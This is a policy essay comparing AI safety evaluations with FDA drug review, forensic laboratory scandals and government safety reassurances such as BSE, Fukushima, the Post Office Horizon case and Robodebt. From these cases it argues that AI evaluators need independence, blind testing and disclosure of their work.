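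Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, and six more months of testing might reveal a fault that would otherwise kill 20,000 people before anyone noticed. Waiting costs 5,000 lives. It is worth it only if:

chance of finding the fault × 20,000 > 5,000

The break-even chance is 25%, so the government should approve the drug now if the reviewers put the chance at 10%, and wait if they put it at 40%. Someone who believes the FDA is too slow has a good reason to argue for accepting more risk, but no reason to want a distorted estimate of that risk, because the government then can't tell which drugs to approve now and which to delay. The objection supports looser standards for some drugs, particularly those for fatal diseases with no other treatment, but it doesn't support pressuring reviewers.

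### When is it legitimate to overrule reviewers?

Reviewers can be wrong, so someone has to be able to overrule them. The cases differ a lot in how much outsiders could see at the time.

| Case | Who pressed | What happened | What outsiders could see at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B, 2004 | Political pressure, according to a court | Acting head of the drug centre refused | The advisers' vote, but not how the decision was made |
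| Plan B, 2011 | Health secretary | She overruled the FDA | The FDA's finding, her order and her reasons |
| Hydroxychloroquine, 2020 | President and, according to Bright, health officials | FDA authorised it, then revoked | The FDA's stated reasons, but not who had asked for what |
| Vaccine standard, 2020 | White House | FDA kept the standard | The standard itself, before any results |
| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Patients and the company | Head of the drug centre approved | The reviewers' objections and her reply |
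| Aducanumab, 2021 | The company and patient groups | FDA approved | The advisers' vote and the statistician's objections, but not the dealings with Biogen |

By this measure, the FDA handled eteplirsen better than it handled Plan B in 2004, even if approving eteplirsen was a mistake. Woodcock had the authority to decide, the reviewers had finished their work, and she answered their objections in writing. The acting head of the drug centre also had the authority to decide on Plan B, but he may have decided before the reviews were complete, and he relied on a reason that the FDA hadn't applied to other products.

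A decision made openly can still be a bad one. Sebelius overruled the FDA openly in 2011, and the court still found her reasons arbitrary. But because she had not changed the FDA's finding, the judge could compare it with her order.

Drug law makes it unnecessarily hard for officials to overrule reviewers honestly. The FDA may approve a drug only if the evidence meets a legal standard, so Woodcock couldn't justify approval by saying that dying boys should be free to try a drug that might not work. She had to make the scientific claim that a very small rise in a protein was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. When the law permits only one kind of reason, people with other reasons will tend to present them as that kind. A government that wants to use a risky AI system should be able to say that it accepts the risk, because otherwise it has a motive to have the risk understated.

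### What carries over to AI

The FDA's mistakes are easier to correct than mistakes in AI safety assessments would be. A randomised trial in a country where the US president had no say ended the argument over hydroxychloroquine within three months. Researchers can run trials for some AI risks, for example by giving half of a group of volunteers access to a model and testing whether that half does better at a task a criminal might attempt. But they can't run a trial to find out whether releasing a model will lead to an attack on the power grid, or whether a much more capable system would escape human control. If an official slants an assessment of one of those risks, there may be no later result to expose it. The nearest substitute for a trial is a second assessment by an evaluator who has the same access to the model but works for a different employer.

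The vaccine standard is easier to copy, because AI evaluators could publish their thresholds before testing a model. They could also keep signed reviews and written dissents, as the FDA does. GAO could reconstruct the Plan B decision because named officials had put their disagreement in writing.

The research on deadlines gives reason to worry about short testing periods, such as the 30-day maximum in Trump's June 2026 order. No one has measured whether AI evaluators miss more problems when rushed, but they have far less time than the FDA's reviewers and no settled list of what to check.

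The right balance between caution and delay may also be different for AI than for drugs. A patient who takes a risky drug usually bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit. If a model helps hackers, many of the victims will be people who never used it. The FDA can also withdraw a drug, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But delaying a useful AI system also does harm, including to hospitals that could be using it.

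The biggest difference between drug and AI assessments is that a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, while in Britain and the US a developer can release a model before the government's evaluators have finished, or even started, assessing it. If a politician cuts the FDA's staff, drugs generally reach patients later. A politician who wants a drug approved needs a decision from the agency, but one who wants an AI model on the market usually needs nothing from the evaluators and can get the same result as an approval by leaving them short of staff or time.

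## What do forensic laboratory scandals show about assessors who serve one side?

Most American crime laboratories belong to police forces or other law enforcement agencies, whose cases often depend on the results. The laboratories are a useful comparison for AI evaluators inside governments that promote AI, because investigators have reviewed thousands of old case files to see what went wrong. Psychologists have also run an experiment in which forensic experts scored the same files for opposite sides.

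### Why the police run crime laboratories

Investigators developed many forensic techniques to help find suspects, and courts only later began to hear the results as evidence. The National Academy of Sciences' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 report that Congress requested, explains that people therefore tended to see examiners as part of the prosecution team rather than as scientists. Keeping examiners close to the police is also convenient, because detectives can easily ask what a test means and the evidence changes hands fewer times.

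Serving one side can bias an assessor's work even if no one orders a false result. The head of a police laboratory usually reports to the head of the police and competes with other police units for money. Detectives decide whose samples to send, so an examiner may never see one from the real culprit. Detectives may also tell the examiner that the suspect has confessed.

Some laboratories also have a small financial stake in police work. *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023) counted 326 laboratories and laboratory networks, about 20% of which received money from asset forfeitures (property the authorities had seized). At the end of 2020, the laboratories had about 710,900 requests that had been pending for more than 30 days, so many examiners were under pressure to hurry, whoever employed them.

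### The FBI's hair testimony

Before DNA testing of hair became routine, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries whether a hair from a crime scene could have come from the defendant. They had no good figures on how many other people had similar hair, so they could justify saying little more than "could have", but many examiners made stronger claims.

In April 2015 the FBI and the Justice Department announced the first results of a review of hair comparison testimony, conducted with two outside groups, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The FBI had by then checked about 500 of nearly 3,000 cases. In 268 of them, an examiner's testimony had counted against the defendant at trial, and in 257 of those trials (96%) the examiner had made erroneous statements, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony*.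 At least 35 of the defendants had received the death penalty, and the review found errors in 33 of their cases. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* reports that by 2018 the FBI had reviewed 484 cases and found erroneous testimony in 93% of them.

An "erroneous" statement here is one that claimed more than the science could support. The hairs may still have come from the defendant, and the defendant may still have been guilty. The figures also cover only testimony that linked a defendant to a crime. Without knowing whether examiners were equally careless when a comparison helped the defence, we can't tell how much of the exaggeration came from loyalty to prosecutors and how much from bad training.

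A few dishonest people can't explain the scandals. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015) reports that 26 of 28 examiners made erroneous statements in court or in laboratory reports, while NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* gives the total as 27. If almost everyone in a laboratory makes the same mistake, a colleague checking the work won't catch it.

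Prosecutors could then exaggerate as well. The Death Penalty Information Center describes a capital case in which the prosecutor told jurors it was "extremely unlikely" that anyone else's hair would be consistent with the hair in evidence. The judge later acknowledged that the expert had compared the hair found on the victim only with the defendant's. Ministers can likewise exaggerate an AI assessment by turning a narrow result into an assurance claim.

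### What North Carolina's laboratory left out

Reports from the laboratory of North Carolina's State Bureau of Investigation (SBI) omitted results that might have helped defendants. In 2010 the state's attorney general, Roy Cooper, asked two former assistant directors of the FBI, Chris Swecker and Mike Wolf, to review the laboratory's blood tests from 1987 to 2003.

Examiners looking for blood usually start with a quick chemical test, which can also react to other substances, and then try to confirm the result with a more specific test. In 35 cases, the lab report said there were indications of blood and no further testing had been done. But the examiners' handwritten notes showed that they had done confirmatory tests, with negative or inconclusive results, according to WRAL's *Peterson defense attorney reviewing SBI testimony*.

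Swecker and Wolf reviewed more than 15,000 files and found 230 cases in which eight analysts had filed incomplete reports. Forty of these had no suspect, which left 190 criminal cases to re-examine, as WRAL's *Outside review finds flaws in 190 SBI prosecutions* reported. Swecker warned against concluding that anyone had been wrongfully convicted. In March 2011 the bureau's own review found 75 more affected defendants (Forensic Resources, *An Independent Review of the SBI Forensic Laboratory*).

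The 230 cases were only about 1.5% of the files, so a small audit could easily have missed them. An auditor who picked 50 files at random would have had about a 46% chance of finding none.

According to the Death Penalty Information Center, Swecker and Wolf blamed badly written policy, weak management and a mindset, encouraged by a section chief, that the police were the laboratory's "main customer". The state's Supreme Court had ruled in 1992 that defendants should be able to see laboratory notes, but they often couldn't, partly because of that mindset. If defence lawyers had received the notes, they could have found the missing results. They wouldn't have needed to prove why an analyst left something out, which can be difficult. Even Swecker and Wolf couldn't determine how one analyst's mistakes had happened or whether they were deliberate.

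### Annie Dookhan and the limits of blaming the police

Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Hinton state laboratory in Massachusetts, faked drug test results for years. The state closed the drug laboratory in August 2012, and in 2017 its highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions because of Dookhan's misconduct, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General.

The Hinton laboratory, where Dookhan worked, belonged to the state's public health service, while public safety bodies ran the other two drug laboratories in Massachusetts, according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Hinton Laboratory Drug Lab Internal Inquiry*. Dookhan may well have wanted to please prosecutors, but taking laboratories away from the police would not have stopped the fraud, because her laboratory was already outside police control.

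The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Inspector General Cunha Releases Hinton Drug Lab Report Finding Dookhan Acted Alone* (2014) describes a 15-month investigation, which found that no chemist other than Dookhan had intentionally falsified results. It also blamed "chronic managerial negligence", poor training and a lack of professional standards. GBH's *Report Dookhan Sole Bad Actor in Drug Lab Scandal* (2014) quotes the inspector general as saying that other chemists had complained repeatedly about Dookhan and that supervisors told them it was not their concern. Dookhan also got through far more samples than anyone else, which should have worried managers. This is what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict when managers can easily see how fast chemists work but not how carefully.

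The inspector general called Dookhan the "sole bad actor", but he also questioned 2,300 tests that she hadn't performed and wanted the samples retested, according to the ABA Journal's *Convicted chemist 'sole bad actor' at Mass. crime lab*.

Retesting is a good way to catch this kind of fraud. A second chemist who tests the same powder honestly will sometimes get a different answer, and most of those disagreements will trace back to one chemist. Retesting would have helped much less with the FBI's hair testimony, because a second examiner would probably have overstated the match too.

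### Scoring the same files for opposite sides

Case files can't easily show whether working for one side changes an expert's judgement. Lawyers choose their experts, so a prosecution expert who finds a defendant dangerous may have tended to judge defendants that way before being hired. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues separated the effect of working for one side from the effect of selection in an experiment published in 2013.

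Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two tools for assessing sex offenders. In return, the trainees had to come back a few weeks later to score case files for $100 each. Of the 118 people who signed up, 108 returned. Each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who claimed to work for the prosecution when meeting half of them and for the defence when meeting the other half. They then scored three or four offenders whom the state was supposedly considering confining after their prison sentences.

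There was no actual case. The researchers had randomly assigned the experts to sides and given them all the same files, which came from real offenders. Only four of the 108 experts suspected anything like this.

One tool was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which gives a score out of 40. On all three main files, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The other tool, the Static-99, relies more on facts such as age and past convictions, and showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

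A jury usually hears one expert from each side, so the researchers also compared every possible pair. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points above the defence expert's. Ordinary disagreement should have produced a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time. Experts often treat a score of 30 as the threshold for psychopathy, so a six-point gap can put the two experts on opposite sides of it.

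The largest effect size was 0.85, according to Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*. This statistic, called d, is calculated as:

d = (average prosecution score − average defence score) / typical spread of scores within a group

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time. With no bias, the figure would be 50%.

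The experts' experience, specialty and attitude to sex offenders didn't predict which of them were biased. The experts also had trouble seeing bias in themselves. Public-sector experts thought private practitioners would be more vulnerable to it, and older experts thought the same of younger ones. Government evaluators who are sure that only commercial auditors favor their clients may be making the same mistake.

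The experiment has several limits:

- It had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's scored too low, or both.
- The lawyer's short talk and the promise of payment came together, so we don't know which mattered more.
- The experts worked from files and never met the offenders. In real cases they may have years of fees at stake, which could make the bias worse, but they also face cross-examination, which could reduce it.
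- The files called for judgement. An additional file, on an offender with a very low psychopathy score, left less room for the two sides to differ.

The published sample sizes also differ slightly. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) gives the number of experts as 100, which may be rounded or may leave some people out. Either number is large enough to make a difference of this size convincing.

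Later evidence is more mixed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany a summary of a child abuse case, and told each that the defence, the victim's side or the court had hired them. Who hired them made no significant difference to how credible they found the child's statement. But those hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those hired by the victim's side. The study was smaller than planned and over half the participants were students, so it might have missed a modest effect on the credibility ratings.

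Otzipka and Volbert also asked half the participants to list rival explanations in a grid and check each piece of evidence against all of them. This didn't significantly reduce the bias. In earlier experiments they review, asking people to consider both sides didn't help either. So a ministry shouldn't expect much from telling its evaluators to keep an open mind.

Studies that randomly assign experts to a side can't show who would choose that work. In Neal's survey of 206 forensic psychologists, about 9% said they would work only for the defence in death penalty cases, and none would work only for the prosecution. The defence-only group tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly. AI evaluators may select themselves in a similar way, since people who worry about dangerous AI have more reason to take a job looking for it. This could partly offset pressure from an adoption campaign, but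 the two biases can't be relied on to cancel out.

### Knowing too much about the case

Contextual bias occurs when information that is irrelevant to a judgement influences it. For example, a fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know about a suspect's confession to compare two prints, but knowing about it can make an unclear print look like a match.

In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged to be a match years earlier. They falsely told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had identified the wrong man. Four of the five no longer called the pair a match. Five people are too few to estimate how common such reversals are, and the false information was unusually strong. The National Academy of Sciences cited the experiment in 2009 but said it couldn't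 assess the size of the bias problem because forensic scientists had done too little to address it.

The usual remedy is to keep unnecessary information away from the examiner. In 2008 a group of scientists and lawyers proposed "sequential unmasking" for DNA. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's DNA profile, so any later change to fit the suspect is on record. Someone else handles the rest of the case file and passes on only what the analyst needs.

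AI evaluators could do some of this. Staff who judge whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon don't need to know which company built the model, or that a minister is about to announce a contract with that company. But the people running the tests usually need to know a lot about the model, and the academy accepted that hiding information isn't feasible for every kind of forensic work either. Evaluators would also still know who employs them, and the employer was the only difference between the two groups in Murrie's experiment.

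### Does separation from the police work?

The academy's main answer to that problem was that Congress should pay states and cities to remove all public forensic laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. It also wanted a new federal agency to set standards, rather than the Justice Department, which it thought had too great a conflict of interest. It considered NIST, the standards institute that now houses the federal AI testing centre, for the job but decided that NIST had too few ties to forensic science. Congress never created the new agency.

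The academy was less strict elsewhere in the same report, where it said laboratories should be "independent of or autonomous within" law enforcement agencies. A police laboratory that controls its own budget and priorities would meet that standard.

Houston is the most encouraging example of separation. In 2014, after years of scandal at its police laboratory, the city handed the work to the Houston Forensic Science Center, a new public body with its own board. The next year the center began mixing fake cases into its analysts' normal work, first in toxicology and then in firearms and drugs, so that analysts in these sections could no longer tell whether a case was real (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015). It also stopped telling second examiners in firearms cases what the first had found. The center later extended the fake cases to DNA and fingerprints (Houston Forensic Science Center,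 2016).

By 2018 the laboratory had completed 901 of these blind tests, and its analysts had recognised only 51 as tests. Analysts who know they are being tested can take extra care, so blind tests give a better idea of their everyday work. The tests also check the whole system, including how staff store evidence and write reports. The law review article *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that such tests could give courts the error rates that most forensic methods lack.

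The firearms results show that blind tests can be hard to interpret. Between December 2015 and June 2021, examiners made 570 judgements in 51 blind cases, and the laboratory rated none of them unsatisfactory. But when the correct answer was a definite match or non-match, examiners answered "inconclusive" 40.3% of the time. They may have been properly cautious about poor evidence, or they may have been afraid of getting a test wrong. An AI evaluator could also avoid errors by never reaching a conclusion, so anyone testing evaluators should count how often they give a useful answer as well as how often they are wrong.

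Houston's record doesn't prove that separation made the work more accurate. Nobody ran the same blind tests when the police were in charge, so there is nothing to compare the results with. A police laboratory with determined managers could also run blind tests, though few laboratories of any kind do. Brooks found that in 2020, 98% of laboratories used tests that the examiner knew about, but only 11% used blind ones.

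Washington DC is the main counterexample. The city moved its laboratory out of the police department in 2012 and made it an independent agency. In 2021 auditors working for the city's prosecutors concluded that firearms examiners had wrongly linked cartridge cases from two killings to the same gun, and that managers had then concealed conflicting results. The national accreditation board suspended the laboratory's accreditation in April and then withdrew it, and the director resigned.

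The original error would have helped a prosecution, even though prosecutors and police no longer ran the laboratory. Separation also couldn't remove the managers' motive to avoid admitting the mistake, since doing so would have damaged the laboratory's reputation. Accreditation hadn't prevented any of this. The error came to light because prosecutors could have other experts examine the same cartridge cases. This slightly complicates the case for separation, because the laboratory's most effective critics were the people it was supposed to be independent from.

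Two laboratories are too few to settle the question, and comparing more would be difficult. Cities often separate a laboratory after a scandal, so the separated ones may have started out worse.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

| Failure | Example | Would separation help? | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts lean towards the side that hired them | Murrie's experiment | Yes, if the new employer has no stake in the result | Have a neutral body appoint them |
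| Irrelevant facts sway a judgement | Dror's fingerprint experiment | A little, because examiners would hear less from detectives | Withhold the facts until the examiner has recorded a result |
| Reports omit unfavourable results | North Carolina | Partly | Give the full notes to both sides |
| Nearly everyone overstates what a method can show | FBI hair testimony | Not much | Measure error rates and set limits on what examiners may claim |
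| One person invents results | Annie Dookhan | No | Retest samples and act on colleagues' complaints |
| Managers hide mistakes | Washington DC | No | Let outsiders re-examine the evidence |

Separating assessors from the side they serve helps most against pressures that come through budgets, promotions and a shared sense of purpose. This is a good reason to remove an AI evaluator from the control of officials whose success depends on adoption. But a separate evaluator could still have poor methods, a dishonest employee or managers who dislike admitting mistakes.

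Blind tests would be the best way to find out how good AI evaluators are. Someone could train a model to have a hidden dangerous ability, submit it for ordinary testing, and see whether the evaluators find and report it. Disguising the test would be harder than in Houston, where a fake drug sample is one of thousands. Evaluators see only a few leading models a year and usually know where each one came from, so developers would have to help. An easier test would be to plant known dangerous answers among the transcripts that evaluators score.

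Disclosure may also help less with AI than it could have in North Carolina. A defendant has a legal right to see the laboratory's notes and a lawyer with a strong reason to search them for mistakes. When a government publishes a favourable AI assessment, the people the system might harm usually have neither.

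## What happens when a government vouches for something it is promoting?

A false laboratory report usually harms one defendant at a time, who has a lawyer, but when a government wrongly vouches for beef, a nuclear plant or a computer system, millions of people may depend on it and hardly any can check. Official inquiries in Britain, Japan and Australia have used internal papers to reconstruct four such cases, which involved governments of both left and right. In each case, somebody in or close to government had written down the problem years before the public learned of it.

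### British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it in late 1986. It had spread because farmers fed cattle protein made from other animals' remains. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both food safety and the farming industry.

Lord Phillips, a judge, led the inquiry that the Labour government set up after taking office in 1997. He found that the ministry had restricted information about BSE in the first half of 1987, largely because it worried about exports and the political reaction. The Department of Health didn't hear about the disease until March 1988. Labour's agriculture minister, Nick Brown, told Parliament that ministers knew by 24 February 1988 that some civil servants suspected a link with human health, and that they didn't tell the public (Hansard, 2001).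 Brown was attacking the Conservatives, but he was drawing on Phillips's evidence.

In February 1989 scientists advising the government judged the risk to people from BSE, or mad cow disease, to be "remote", but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. For years afterwards, officials cited the judgment as if it were settled science and mostly forgot the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. The government's chief medical officer, who had no responsibility for farming, also said that everyone could eat beef safely. In March 1996 ministers announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The human form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

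Phillips didn't think ministers had lied, because most of them believed what they said. The Independent quotes his finding that many of those involved felt "in their heart of hearts" that it would never happen. He also concluded that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, which weakens the case for blaming its dual mandate. In his account, the government was so afraid of a public scare that it turned an uncertain judgement into a promise. He recommended that an advisory committee "should not water down its formulated assessment of risk" to avoid alarming people.

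The reassurance may also have weakened the precautions. In 1989 the government banned cattle brains and spinal cords from human food, but slaughterhouses often left pieces of spinal cord on the carcass. Brown told MPs that Phillips had found serious enforcement failures, which political enthusiasm for deregulation had made worse. Workers who keep hearing that beef is safe anyway also have less reason to remove all the spinal cord.

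Some scientists outside the ministry objected but complained that they couldn't get its data. The Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000, was meant to fix this. It has no duty to help farmers, it answers to Parliament through health ministers, and it has a legal right to publish its advice. In 2001 the trade news site Just Food credited it with giving the independent advice that had been missing during the BSE crisis, though the agency was barely a year old at the time. The government abolished the agriculture ministry in June 2001.

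### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament set up its own commission with a legal right to demand documents. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) interviewed 1,167 people and called the accident "manmade".

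The safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. NISA and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had prepared nothing to prevent this, but it gave the company no specific instructions.

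Much the same happened with earthquakes. After new guidelines came out in 2006, NISA told operators to check by June 2009 whether their plants met them. TEPCO privately moved its own deadline to January 2016, and NISA went along with it. When the earthquake struck, TEPCO had made none of the required reinforcements to the three oldest reactors.

The public heard instead that "the safety of nuclear power is guaranteed". Regulators who have said this for years find it hard to order a higher sea wall, because the order implies that the old wall might fail. The commission found that regulators and operators also both feared lawsuits and shutdowns. NISA once told the operators that they needn't prepare for a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification.

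Outsiders had little chance to object, because NISA published nothing about its tsunami evaluations and kept no records of them. It also ignored several of the commission's requests for evidence until the commission used its legal powers.

The Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government separately from METI, was well placed to object. In 2006 it began updating the emergency guidelines to match international standards. But it worried that extra precautions would alarm residents whom officials had repeatedly reassured, and might turn people against a project to use plutonium fuel. It still hadn't finished the update when the accident happened.

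The Diet's investigators thought NISA's place inside METI made matters worse, but they also blamed a lack of expertise, the industry's lobbying and officials' loyalty to their own organisations. Their chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, put much of the blame on Japanese culture, including "reflexive obedience". This cultural explanation is hard to test, and it can't account for why British and Australian officials behaved in similar ways.

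Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The investigators had wanted a regulator that was independent of promoters, operators and politicians, and that published minutes of its meetings with all three. They also wanted the Diet to have the final choice of commissioners, and wanted staff barred from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. The NRA started work on 19 September 2012, before the Diet had approved its five commissioners, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*.

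The NRA has shown that it can refuse to let a reactor restart. The owner of the Tsuruga-2 reactor applied to restart it in 2015. S&P Global's *Japan's NRA calls JAPC president to appear* (2024) reports that NRA staff found that the reactor didn't meet the standards. In November 2024, the NRA formally rejected a restart application for the first time.

The NRA has also changed rules in the direction the government wanted. In February 2023, days after Fumio Kishida's cabinet adopted a plan to maximise nuclear power, the NRA approved a new system for ageing reactors that set no maximum lifetime, according to Claims Journal (2023). The old 60-year limit moved into a law that METI controls, and reactors could run for longer because time spent shut down could be excluded, as the industry body JAIF explains. One of the five commissioners, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change.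 In April 2026 the NRA approved a plan to start the five-year deadline for building antiterrorism facilities when a reactor begins operating, which is later than before (Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026)).

Both changes concern how much risk to accept and for how long, and neither is evidence that anyone altered a finding. Ishiwatari's vote was public, which is an improvement on NISA, where staff left no record of their doubts. METI now also has a reason to protect the NRA's reputation. In *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, the ministry counts 14 reactors back in operation by August 2025 and stresses that an independent organisation checks their safety.

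### The Post Office's accounting system

Horizon is the computer system that British post offices use for their accounts. ICL, owned by Japan's Fujitsu, began developing it in 1996, partly to pay welfare benefits by card. By 1998 it was late, and Tony Blair's Labour government had to decide whether to continue.

That December, Blair's adviser Geoff Mulgan warned him that the system might be unreliable. Blair wrote on the memo that there must surely be a clear view on this. Peter Mandelson, the trade secretary, wanted to go ahead and pointed out that independent experts had called the design viable and robust. The government was also worried about its relations with Fujitsu, a large investor in Britain. In May 1999 it dropped the benefit card but kept the rest.

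The experts had mainly considered whether ICL could deliver the project. They hadn't established that Horizon's figures were reliable enough to convict someone of theft. A 1998 review inside ICL had found some of the accounting software's code so poor that its author seemed not to understand basic programming, but ICL didn't give that review to the Post Office. The Post Office began installing Horizon in branches in about September 1999 and finished by early 2002, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025).

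When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office made the people who ran its branches repay it, and prosecuted many of them. It was therefore the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it also owned the main evidence. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. The people running branches could rarely do that because they had no access to Fujitsu's fault records.

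In 2010 a Post Office manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He later told the inquiry that his managing director had asked him for the reasons to be confident in the system. The report advised against an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court, and any sign of doubt could halt prosecutions.

Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired outside reviewers in 2012, a small firm of forensic accountants named Second Sight. In July 2013 the firm reported that it had so far found no system-wide problem, but that known faults had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised the lack of a system-wide problem, just as British ministers had emphasised the word "remote". That month, a barrister told the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had failed to disclose faults he knew about when giving evidence on its behalf.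 The Post Office ended Second Sight's contract in March 2015, when the firm was about to finish its final report. The government owned the Post Office, and ministers kept telling Parliament that nobody had found a systemic fault.

Post Office branch managers eventually got the evidence by suing. In December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024, and in 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

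The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that about 1,000 people had been wrongly prosecuted and convicted, that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon, and that Post Office bosses should have known the system was faulty. But the volume mainly covers the harm and compensation. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), the rest couldn't appear before September 2026 because Williams had to let the people he planned to criticise respond first. The police were waiting for the rest of the report before recommending charges.

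### Robodebt

Australia's conservative Coalition government approved Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme compared what people had told the welfare agency with their tax records. The difficulty was that benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, whereas the tax office held annual figures. Where nobody supplied better evidence, the scheme assumed that:

income in each fortnight = annual income ÷ 26

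Suppose someone earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June, truthfully reporting no income. The formula averaged those earnings to A$500 a fortnight across the year, so the person appeared to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. They then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year still indicated that the law didn't need to change. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, an official at the agency that would run Robodebt, intentionally misled social services officials while they were preparing the cabinet submission.

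Complaints about Robodebt reached the newspapers at the start of 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates how government departments treat the public, opened an inquiry. According to the anti-corruption commission, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at social services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry. That April the Ombudsman criticised how the department had explained and run the scheme, but said the debts were accurate based on the information the department had. This meant very little, because the complaint was that the information was wrong. Ministers and officials still cited the Ombudsman's statement to defend the scheme.

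The Ombudsman could have done more, even without knowing about the deception. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), in a passage quoted by The Canberra Times, said the office should have considered getting its own legal advice, or at least recommended that the department consult outside lawyers. The Commission also examined other checks that hadn't stopped the scheme, including the tribunal that hears appeals about benefits. Its members had ruled against income averaging in individual cases, but the department paid without appealing, so the rulings stayed private and the department kept using the method. In 2018 an outside law firm told social services that the scheme was probably unlawful, but social services left the advice in draft.

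A court resolved the dispute in November 2019. By then the government had recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to The New Daily (2024). Press reports put its 2020 settlement with them at A$1.2 billion or A$1.8 billion, depending largely on how many cancelled debts they include. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

In July 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Anthony Albanese, whose Labor government had replaced the Coalition and set up the inquiry, repeated those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023), and was struck by how far officials would go to please ministers who wanted savings. According to the Goulburn Post,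 it also faulted two ministers, Alan Tudge for using the media to discourage criticism and Christian Porter for not asking to see any legal advice his department had.

Few individuals have faced serious consequences. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that Kathryn Campbell, who had run the agency behind the scheme, committed 12 breaches of official standards. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate anyone, but reopened the matter after its inspector criticised how its head handled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 the commission published corruption findings against Withnell and Wilson and cleared four others, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015. It didn't recommend prosecutions, because key admissions made to its investigators can't be used in a criminal trial.

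The commission thought reforms since 2023, including changes to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman, should be enough to prevent a repeat. Those reforms will probably deter officials more than the punishments, which came up to eleven years after the conduct.

### Does a dual mandate cause false reassurance?

These four cases are weaker evidence than they look for the natural conclusion that no single body should both promote something and judge its safety. Governments have often reached that conclusion after a disaster, though the United States reached it without one when it created its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1970s.

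Inquiries study failures. Suppose a country has 50 safety bodies, 40 of them with dual mandates, and that one in ten of each kind eventually fails badly. There will be four failures with a dual mandate and one without. Anyone who reads the five inquiry reports will find a dual mandate in 80% of them, even though it made no difference:

(4 failures ÷ 40 bodies) ÷ (1 failure ÷ 10 bodies) = 1

Doing this calculation properly would require counting the bodies that never failed, which none of these inquiries had any reason to do. Investigators also know the outcome, so an ordinary delay can look like negligence.

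The selection of cases could also leave out false reassurances that were never exposed. If the tsunami had not come in 2011, NISA's silence would probably still be a secret. The Diet's investigators thought that many of the facts might never have come out without their inquiry. Other regulators may have misled the public just as badly, with no disaster to expose them.

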